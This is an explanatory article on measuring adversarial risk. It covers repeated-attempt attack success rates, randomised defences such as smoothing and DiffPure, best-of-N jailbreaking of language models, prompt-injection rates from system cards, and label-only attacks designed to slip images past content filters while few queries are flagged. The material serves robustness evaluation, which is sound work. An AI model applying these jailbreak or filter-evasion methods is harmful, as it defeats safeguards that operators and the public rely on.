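A real attacker can usually try again after a failure, so even a trustworthy robust accuracy doesn't directly give the attacker's chance of success. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that the best defended image classifiers usually keep 50% to 70% accuracy under attack. At 70%, he said, an attacker can try four times and one attempt will probably work. He thinks nobody would call a malware detector good if one in four malicious files got past it.

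If each attempt fails with probability 0.7 and the attempts are independent, all four fail with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 0.76. For a robust accuracy R and k attempts, the formula is

chance of at least one success = 1 − Rᵏ

| Robust accuracy | Success within 4 attempts | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
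| 50% | 94% | 1 | 7 |
| 70% | 76% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 34% | 7 | 44 |
| 99% | 4% | 69 | 459 |
| 99.999% | 0.004% | about 69,000 | about 461,000 |

Carlini contrasted 70% with the last row, the "five nines" of reliability that he says machine learning never reaches. When robust accuracy is near 100%, cutting the failure rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts.

The attack success rate among initially correct images understates an attacker's chance of success on a random image, because it leaves out images the model already misclassifies. In the earlier example with 54% robust accuracy, an attacker who picks a random image gets a wrong answer from the model 46% of the time, not 42.6%.

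### What counts as an attempt

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Whether this is true depends on what the attacker changes between attempts.

If robust accuracy is 70%, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, provided the attacker uses a different image each time and draws the images at random from the same kind of data as the test set. Someone with many malicious files who needs only one to get through is in roughly this position. An attempt here means a complete attack on one image, which can involve running the model many times. AutoAttack runs the model several thousand times on each image that survives, so four attempts can take more than 20,000 runs.

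Submitting the same altered image again gains nothing if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. As Lucas and colleagues point out, such a model classifies any given input correctly either 0% or 100% of the time, so the thousandth submission ends like the first. (A model with random components may give in eventually.)

An attacker may also use each answer to improve the next input, as Square Attack does, so the attempts aren't independent. Robust accuracy doesn't show how many queries the attacker needs, because it measures only whether the search had succeeded by the end. That number matters if queries cost money or attract attention.

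An attacker who has the model's weights can make all these attempts on their own computer, throw away the failures and submit one image that they already know will work. At 70% robust accuracy, they need to attack 3.3 images on average to find one. A rule that blocks users after several failures won't stop them, because the defender never sees the failures.

Real products are less predictable than this. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a security review of deployed systems with millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. The review gives no success rate and doesn't explain the failures, but it mentions that physical objects designed to fool a camera worked in some video frames and not in others. An attacker can't fully test such an object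 offline.

Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This helps more when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If the system allows only two attempts, an attacker with a 30% chance on each still succeeds 51% of the time, while one with a 1% chance succeeds about 2% of the time.

### Repeated attempts on one target

Many attackers can't move on to another target. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer one particular forbidden question has to keep trying with that question. The average success rate isn't enough to work out this attacker's chances, because it doesn't show how much success rates vary between targets.

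The table shows three sets of targets. In each, a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time on average.

| How the targets differ | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 13 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target falls with probability 0.3 | 30% | 76% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Success rates follow a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| 30% of targets always fall and the rest never do | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

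The Beta distribution is a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. With the parameters 0.3 and 0.7, many targets are almost impossible to break, some are very easy and the rest lie in between.

All three rows follow from one formula. If target i falls with probability pᵢ on each attempt, it survives k independent attempts with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, average this over all n targets. The result is the attack success rate at k, the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds:

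ASR@k = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

The "try four times" calculation averages the success rates first and takes the power afterwards. This gives a higher answer because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average point. The average chance of survival is therefore at least (1 − p̄)ᵏ, where p̄ is the mean success rate. It is also at most 1 − p̄, because further attempts can't make a target more likely to survive. Together these give

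p̄ ≤ ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ

If a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time on average across targets, the average chance of at least one success in four attempts is between 30% and 76%. It is 76% only if all targets are equally hard, and 30% only if every attempt succeeds on some targets and every attempt fails on the rest.

With two attempts per target, differences in success rates between targets reduce the attacker's average chance of at least one success by exactly the variance of those rates, because the average of (1 − pᵢ)² equals (1 − p̄)² plus the variance. If all targets have the same success rate, the chance is 51%. The Beta distribution has a variance of 0.105, which lowers the chance to 40.5%, and the all-or-nothing case has a variance of 0.21, which lowers it to 30%.

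A failed attempt is evidence that the target is hard to attack. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of success is 30% on the first attempt, 15% on the second if the first failed, and 10% and 7.5% on the third and fourth if all earlier attempts failed. The chance drops because the remaining targets are increasingly those on which attacks rarely succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact result for any Beta(α, β) distribution. For Beta(0.3, 0.7) and four attempts, their formula reduces to a short product:

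average chance of survival = (0.7 × 1.7 × 2.7 × 3.7) / (1 × 2 × 3 × 4) = 0.495

Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a new random target for each attempt. Differences between targets then no longer affect the overall chance of success, and at least one of four attempts succeeds 76% of the time in all three rows of the table.

An image classifier that always gives the same answer for the same image belongs in the bottom row, provided that the attack has converged. The attack breaks 30% of the images, and rerunning it on the rest breaks no more. Carlini's 76% therefore applies to an attacker who will accept any image, while one who needs a particular image has a 30% chance of success. If the attack hasn't converged, new random starts will break a few more images, but only until the measured robust accuracy falls to its true value.

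### Repeated attempts on language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail many times and then succeed. Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, sampling each combination of attack, model and request 10,000 times. The table shows three attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Two of them use trained language models: ADV-LLM writes text that the attacker adds to the request, and Jailbreak-R1 rewrites the request. The third, text augmentation, randomly scrambles letters and capitals.

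| Attack | Average success per attempt, from the fitted distribution | Fitted α | Measured success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 27% | 0.16 | 75% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 20% | 0.99 | 99.97% |
| Text augmentation | 15% | 0.37 | 93% |

ADV-LLM had the highest success rate on a single attempt but the lowest over 1,000 attempts. Text augmentation had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. If ADV-LLM had the same 27% chance of success on every request at each attempt, it would have succeeded on 99% of requests within 15 attempts.

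The parameter α describes how many targets have success rates close to zero, and a smaller α means more of them. After many attempts, the share of unbroken requests shrinks roughly in proportion to k to the power −α. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 69% of the unbroken requests standing if α is 0.16, but only 10% if it is 0.99. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round and links a small α to rapidly growing risk, which contradicts the paper's own formula and data.)

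Schaeffer and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Each target's chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so after k attempts, most targets with a per-attempt success rate well above 1/k have been broken and most of those well below it have not. The attacker's average success across all targets therefore depends on how many have success rates near zero. If enough do, the average improves far more slowly than the attacker's chance against any single target. The researchers found this pattern on several leading models in data from the same 159 requests. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B, where every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard targets to slow the average.

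These hard targets are difficult to measure. If each attempt on a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 will succeed. An evaluator who stops at 100 will probably record a success rate of zero. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success within 1,000. Their average error was 12.04 percentage points when they used each request's observed rate, and 1.66 points when they fitted a Beta distribution to all the requests together.

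The Beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations tested. It assumes that repeated attempts will eventually succeed on every request. If the attack never works on some requests, the success rate levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues offer an extended formula for this case. Their estimates apply only to the requests they tested, and a set with more hard requests would have a different α.

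Two attacks can also have similar average success rates on a single attempt but very different rates over repeated attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled replies from two Llama 2 chat models to 100 harmful prompts, drawing 49 replies per prompt at each of 49 settings. Some settings differed in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Success on a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single reply, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which repetition turns into a large one.

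A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack had 392 attempts at each prompt, and the older one had a single attempt. With 392 attempts, even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once 98% of the time. They also sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each at a high temperature and counted a success on 83% of them. In an earlier evaluation of the same model, which used a different judge, the best of 17 specialised attacks scored 88%.

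Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the judge will report a false success. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of reporting at least one false success over 49 harmless replies.

### What robust accuracy leaves out

Besides the number of attempts, an attacker's chances depend on several things that robust accuracy doesn't measure.

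Evtimov and colleagues argue that most real attackers can't make tiny changes to individual pixels. They cite an experiment in which researchers projected false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road, causing a self-driving car to stop or leave its lane. Robust accuracy measured within a pixel budget doesn't cover this attack, so a vision system could score 99.999% and still react to the projections.

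Robust accuracy is an average over test images, but attackers can choose which images to use. Suppose a model has 80% robust accuracy on eight classes and 30% on the other two. If the classes are equally common, the average is 70%. An attacker who uses only images from those two classes succeeds 70% of the time on the first attempt and 91% of the time within two attempts.

**Unequal harms.** Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, defenders may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless. A detector with 70% robust accuracy on 500 malicious and 500 harmless files makes 300 errors. If all 300 are malicious files that got through, 60% of the malware evades the detector, and an attacker who tries four different files has a 97% chance of getting at least one through. Robust accuracy is still 70% if all 300 are harmless files that the detector blocked, but then no malware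 gets through.

An attacker with full access may succeed on more than 30% of random images by using a better method than the evaluator tried. Evtimov and colleagues object that a benchmark score is based on an attacker whose abilities never change.

Some omissions make the danger look greater than it is. An attacker who can only submit queries, or who needs a stop sign to be classified as a particular speed limit sign, will usually succeed less often than the attacker in a white-box, untargeted evaluation. Others may not attack at all, because it would cost more than they could gain. Robust accuracy therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk to a real system.

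### The case for the measure

Carlini also called 70% "a remarkable achievement on top of 0". An ordinary classifier has almost no robust accuracy at the usual budgets, so an attacker can succeed on nearly any image. Against a model with 70% robust accuracy, an attacker who needs one particular image will usually fail. The improvement helps much less against an attacker who can choose from a thousand images.

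Carlini and colleagues also give two reasons for measuring robustness besides stopping attackers. The first is to find rare failures that random testing would miss. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, while a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. The second is to track how far machine learning still is from human ability, since small changes that barely affect people can reduce an accurate model to guessing. For either purpose, it doesn't matter that an attacker could try four times.

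Robust accuracy is also useful for comparing models. Evtimov and colleagues accept that shared benchmarks have helped researchers compare methods and follow progress, and object only to treating a good score as proof of security. The best CIFAR-10 result rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to 73.71%, which cut the share of images that fail by 23%. As a result, an attacker who can use any image needs 16 attempts for a 99% chance of success, up from 12.

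## Resubmitting to a model whose answers vary

If an input fails against a language model or a defence with random components, an attacker can send the same input again and may get a different answer. Resubmitting is pointless against a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

### The nag factor

Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the nag factor, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. The attacker needs no gradients and sees only the winning label. If the model classifies an input correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

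chance that all N tries are correct = pᴺ

If the model classifies an input correctly with probability p = 0.99 on each try, it is right on all of 100 tries only 37% of the time. A deterministic version of the model makes the same random choices on every run, so its answer to that input never changes.

Lucas and colleagues state that pᴺ can never exceed the accuracy of the deterministic version. This is true on average but not for every input. Suppose p is 0.9 for some image. If a developer fixes the random choices, there is a 90% chance that the resulting model always gets this image right and a 10% chance that it always gets it wrong. In the second case, the random version would have been better. Over many such images, the deterministic version gets about 90% right after any number of tries, while the random version gets only about 35% right ten times in a row.

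The generative classifier by Li and colleagues had this weakness even without an attack. Before Tramèr and colleagues found their successful loss for it, they tried a few thousand random changes per image, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50%. This drop need not have meant that the model was sensitive to noise, because it also misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. It scored each class from only ten random codes, so the scores varied a lot. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same image 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of getting an error, and 45 tries give a 90% chance. At 10%, seven tries are enough for an even chance. This works even with a perturbation budget of zero, because the attacker doesn't change the image.

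Drawing more codes would steady the scores but slow the classifier down. Tramèr's group also tried fixing the codes on the digit model, which left its accuracy unchanged. Each adversarial digit had fooled the random version about 90% of the time, and the attack succeeded every time against the fixed version. Fixing the codes stopped the answers from varying but didn't remove the adversarial examples. If random changes to images seem to defeat a randomised defence, resubmitting the unaltered images the same number of times can help show whether the changes are responsible.

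### Randomised smoothing with a fixed seed

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer, which varies less than the answer for a single copy. Lucas and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the underlying classifier. They shuffled the answers into groups of n and treated the most common answer in each group as one prediction. The defence's developers had used n = 100, which gives 1,000 predictions per image, enough to estimate p for each image. For the deterministic version, Lucas's group fixed the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so that every prediction used the same noise.

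The random version did worse than the deterministic one under repeated submission at every n tested, including 100. The defence's own noise was the only change to the images, so this loss comes from images that were already hard for the model to classify. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gets 60% of an image's noisy copies right. A vote of 100 copies is then wrong about 2% of the time, and around 30 tries give an even chance of an error. If the classifier gets 90% of the copies right, the vote is almost never wrong and resubmitting the image is pointless.

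Lucas and colleagues then attacked both versions with PGD. The two had about the same robust accuracy once the vote included at least five copies. The results were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise and then adjusts the image to make it more typical, as scored by an energy-based model. The protection seems to come from the voting in the first defence and the adjustment in the second, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

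Fixing the seed does remove randomised smoothing's certificate, which depends on estimating how the classifier would vote over fresh noise. If every prediction uses the same 100 noise patterns and the attacker knows them, the attacker can look for a change that only has to work against those patterns. Lucas and colleagues point out that this should make the deterministic version easier to attack, yet PGD did no better against it than against the randomised version. This result is reassuring, but it is much weaker evidence than a proof. A developer who needs the certificate has to keep the randomness, and can reduce the errors by taking the vote over more noise samples.

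### Later attacks on DiffPure

The case for fixing the seed is weaker for DiffPure, a purification defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating diffusion model. Lucas and colleagues attacked it with Auto-PGD and measured 88% robust accuracy with the usual randomness, 67% with one fixed seed and 83% when the defence alternated between two. With three seeds, the defence did as well as the random version. They emphasise that a single seed keeps about three quarters of the robustness, but a loss of 21 percentage points is hard to reconcile with their general claim that deterministic versions are similarly robust.

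The randomness might protect images, or it might only make the attack worse at finding adversarial examples. DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) then found that PGD works better than AutoAttack on such defences. *ADBM* (2024) also used PGD, with the full gradient through the cleaning process and an average over many random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) gives the resulting robust accuracies as 46.84% and 45.83%. *ADBM* reports that more steps or more draws didn't strengthen its attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws in advance, which lowered robust accuracy to 16.8%.

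Lucas's three figures therefore probably come from an attack that was too weak to show how much the randomness contributes. The later results suggest it contributes nearly 30 points. Liu and Wei explain why the contribution is so large. When they purified the same image with different noise, the directions it moved had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they kept the noise fixed and varied the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93. A change designed for one draw of noise thus tends to fail on the next, and averaging over draws gives the attacker only a compromise between them.

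Liu and Wei call this extra accuracy gradient masking and count only the accuracy under fixed noise as genuine. That seems too strict when the attacker has a single try, because they can't know the next draw and so can't use the attack that leaves 16.8%. An attacker who can resubmit gets a new draw each time, but fixing the seed to prevent this would expose the defence to the stronger attack, since an evaluator has to assume that the attacker knows the seed. Lucas and colleagues measured the nag factor only for randomised smoothing, so it is unclear how many tries would make a random DiffPure do worse than a fixed one.

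*TARO* (2026) reports a still lower figure, 0.0% robust accuracy, for a variant of DiffPure under a different threat model. The attack, DiffBreak, spreads smooth changes over the image and limits how different it looks instead of using a standard norm. The test used 64 images in each of three trials.

Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators of random defences first fix a single random draw. If the attack fails against it, the attack is probably faulty. Once the attack works, the evaluator can reintroduce the randomness gradually and check that the success rate begins to fall. Resubmission matters little if the final attack is good enough. Athalye and colleagues reduced a random-resizing defence to 0% accuracy while counting an image as broken only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten. An adversarial example that works 90% of the time would pass that test only 35% of the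 time.

### How success grows with repeated attempts on language models

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repetition on eight language models. They sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of the 159 HarmBench requests and stopped at the first reply that an automatic judge flagged as harmful. People then reviewed the flagged replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once without alterations. This rose to 41% with up to 100 altered versions per request and 78% with up to 10,000.

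Making the model less random doesn't stop this attack. At a temperature of 0, a language model nearly always picks the most likely next word, which is roughly like fixing the seed of an image defence. The attack still works because the altered requests differ from one another, though its final success rate fell by 0.7% to 27.7%, depending on the model. On the models compared, sending 500 altered versions of a request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as sending the unaltered request 500 times at a temperature of 1. Many of the successes were partly luck. When Hughes's group resent altered requests that had worked once, the requests worked again 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

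Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth in success with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(0.41) is 0.89 and −log(0.78) is 0.25, so b is about 0.28. Making ten times as many attempts therefore divides −log(ASR) by 1.9. A curve through these two points gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted success rates at 7,200 or 10,000, the average error was 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio. The predictions were usually too low for the models that were easiest to break.

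Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this curve appears only if the success rates of the hardest requests also follow a power law, with the share of requests below a small success rate x proportional to xᵇ. With b = 0.28, about half of the requests with a success rate below 1 in 1,000 also have one below 1 in 10,000. In their simulated data, estimating b from this distribution gave about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly. They suspect that the pattern arises partly because people design tests to range from easy to hard, in which case b depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model.

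The more recent *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success starts to rise faster after many attempts, and the paper attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test. Any finite list has a hardest request. If that request succeeds once in 5,000 attempts, then well beyond 5,000 attempts nearly every request has succeeded, and the fraction that hasn't shrinks exponentially. A curve fitted to the middle of the range may therefore underestimate success at higher numbers of attempts.

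### Forecasting from a small test

Feng and colleagues use the α of their fitted Beta distribution to predict success at N attempts from a test with n attempts per request:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

If the attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 40% of the remaining requests will still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts, so the forecast success rate is 84%. In one of their tests, a forecast based on ten attempts per request predicted a success rate of 93.05% within 50 attempts, and the measured rate was 93.3%. Using each request's observed success rate instead gave a forecast of 70.57%.

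The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that three attacks would reach 95% success after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The attacks actually took 484, 320 and 223. The forecasts require only a moderately large set of requests. Cutting the set from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

For a model with many users, the danger may come from one unusual query among millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a test with far fewer queries to estimate how likely the worst of n future queries is to produce a harmful output. They compute the probability p of a harmful output for each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly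 as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful output and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast exponent for 10,000 queries is then 2.67, which is a chance of about 1 in 460. For 100,000 queries, the forecast chance is about 1 in 60.

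Jones and colleagues tested this on generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and an attacker who adapts to the model can break that assumption.

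All of these estimates also depend on what counts as a separate attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ. To check this, it proposes counting the distinct replies to each request, dividing by N and reporting the median across requests. In its main experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00. If a model gave the same reply to all 100 attempts at each request, the median would be 0.01, and the success rate at 100 attempts would equal the rate at one attempt.

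### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Some AI developers now report how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts. They publish these rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. The best-covered attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.6 system card, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming every attempt on every target has the same chance of success.

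| Model and test | Attempts | Measured success | With equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

Opus 4.5 looks fairly safe at one attempt and unsafe at 100. The attack success rate is close to the equal-chances calculation after ten attempts but far below it after 100, presumably because the remaining targets are much harder. Someone who extrapolated from the first ten attempts would have expected attacks to succeed on almost every target within 100.

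Comparing rates at different numbers of attempts can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 3.1% after one attempt and 20.0% after 15, while Claude Sonnet 5's is 5.9% after 15, so Sol ranks ahead only if its one-attempt rate is compared with Sonnet's 15-attempt rate. Claude Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was only 2.0%, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's after one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, so repeated attempts have become less effective against Anthropic's models, at least on this benchmark.

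The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with extra safeguards. A success rate of zero should be reported with its sample size. Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, but if these were a random sample of possible scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence.

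Few developers publish enough results for such comparisons. According to VentureBeat's June 2026 survey of safety documents, Anthropic reported prompt-injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test with known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta's results didn't show how the attack success rate changes with repeated attempts.

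## Attackers who can only query, and what queries cost

Someone attacking a commercial service usually doesn't have the model's weights, so they can't compute a gradient. They can estimate one from the service's answers, but each estimate requires queries, and many queries may draw attention.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a service returns class probabilities, the attacker can calculate margin loss from them as log p_max − log p_y. To find out how the loss depends on one colour value, they change that value slightly, submit the image again and divide the change in the loss by the change in the value. This is a finite difference:

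gᵢ ≈ [L(x + ηeᵢ) − L(x)] / η

Here η is the size of the change, and eᵢ means that only value i changes. Suppose an image has three colour values, each between 0 and 1, and η is 0.01.

| Query | Margin | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | −0.800 | |
| First value raised by 0.01 | −0.770 | 3.0 |
| Second value raised by 0.01 | −0.812 | −1.2 |
| Third value raised by 0.01 | −0.795 | 0.5 |

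With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the attacker raises the first and third values by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.2. If the slopes stay constant, the margin rises by 0.2 × (3.0 + 1.2 + 0.5) = 0.94, from −0.80 to 0.14, and the model misclassifies the input. The attacker confirms the misclassification with a fifth query.

The same method needs 3,073 queries for one gradient on a CIFAR-10 image, and over 30,000 for ten steps of PGD. To save queries, attackers change all the values at once in a random direction. In the example, raising the first two values and lowering the third by 0.01 increases the margin by 0.013, a slope of 1.3. Multiplying this slope by the direction gives an estimate of (1.3, 1.3, −1.3). Two of the three signs are wrong, but the average of the estimates from all four such directions (counting opposites as one) is exactly the true gradient, (3.0, −1.2, 0.5). The saving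 comes when an image has thousands of values, because the attacker can then accept a rough estimate from far fewer directions than there are values.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) points out that a service can make this harder by rounding its scores or adding noise to them. The service can also return only the predicted label.

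### Searching with labels only

A tiny change to an image hardly ever changes its label, so finite differences of the label are nearly always zero. Attackers instead pick a direction from the original image and measure how far they have to go before the label changes. This distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so they can reduce it gradually by adjusting the direction.

An attacker can use binary search to find the decision boundary between the original image and one that the model misclassifies. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

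Attacks differ mainly in how they look for a better direction. OPT measures the distance along many nearby directions, with a binary search for each. HopSkipJump submits random small changes rᵢ around a point on the boundary and records zᵢ = 1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average

δ = (1/n) Σ zᵢrᵢ

points roughly towards the misclassified side. Each answer contains less information than a distance but costs one query instead of about ten. The attack takes a step along δ, returns to the boundary by binary search and repeats, so it moves along the boundary towards the original image. RayS considers only directions in which every colour value changes by the same amount, up or down, and flips the signs of whole blocks of pixels.

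*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared such attacks on an undefended ImageNet network. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median change of 10 in L2 or 8/255 in L-infinity. The last column counts the queries that the model still assigned to the original class.

| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Still in the original class |
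|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 |

### Transfer from a substitute model

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies pure transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model without querying the target. According to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), success depends on how similar the two models are, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that success is not guaranteed.

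A substitute can also guide a search that does use queries. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.018 with the true gradient. If the substitute's gradient has a correlation of 0.2, an attacker using random directions would have to measure the slope along about 120 of them to do as well, because n perpendicular random directions capture on average n/3,072 of the gradient's squared length. The attacker can compute the substitute's gradient at every step without a query. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined substitute gradients with random directions in a label-only attack that used queries more efficiently than 11 earlier methods.

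A substitute model saves fewer queries if the attacker has to query the target for the outputs to train it on. If the target is a content filter, some of those training queries would have to be prohibited images.

### White-box accuracy as a floor

A white-box attacker can also run any query-only attack. For the same images and perturbation budget, a query-only attack on a deterministic model therefore cannot reduce accuracy below the true white-box robust accuracy. It can reduce accuracy below the measured white-box figure if the white-box attack was faulty.

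When an attacker has few queries, a model's measured accuracy can stay far above its true robust accuracy. For example, one of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models was 40 points more accurate under Square Attack, which used 5,000 queries, than under the full AutoAttack. With unlimited queries, the attacker could submit every allowed version of the image, so measured accuracy would equal true robust accuracy.

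*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines query complexity as the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker cause at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker could, with 99% probability over the random choice of training data. If a white-box attacker can make a model wrong on 60% of inputs, the query-limited attacker must make it wrong on at least 30%. This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. They make all their queries first, then commit to a change for every possible input.

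The main result is a lower bound on the number of queries q:

q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ) / P]

Here κ is the allowed probability of failure, 0.01 in the definition above. P is the highest chance that any plan fixed in advance has of reaching half the white-box error on a randomly trained model. The bound holds because q yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2^q different plans, which together succeed on at most a share 2^q · P of the possible models. If P is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound is large only when P is extremely small, which requires a decision boundary that varies a lot from one training set to another.

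Głuch and Urbanke show that this happens with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries needed to reach a given share of the white-box error grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each example affects only the nearby part of the boundary, so learning about one part reveals little about the rest. These results concern artificial tasks and count the queries for a plan covering all inputs, so they don't predict how many queries it takes to get one picture past a real filter.

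### When some queries cost more than others

Most comparisons of query-only attacks count every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues object that a filter for banned content reacts very differently to a holiday photo and to a banned picture. They call a query flagged if the filter classifies it as bad, and propose minimising

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one, such as a step towards losing the account. At least half of the queries in every attack they measured would have been flagged.

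Binary search is a poor choice under this formula because the filter flags about half of its queries. The attacker can instead start from the accepted image and move towards the original in small steps until the filter flags a query. The same method solves the old puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only one egg. With two eggs, you take large steps until the first one breaks, then small steps up from the last safe floor.

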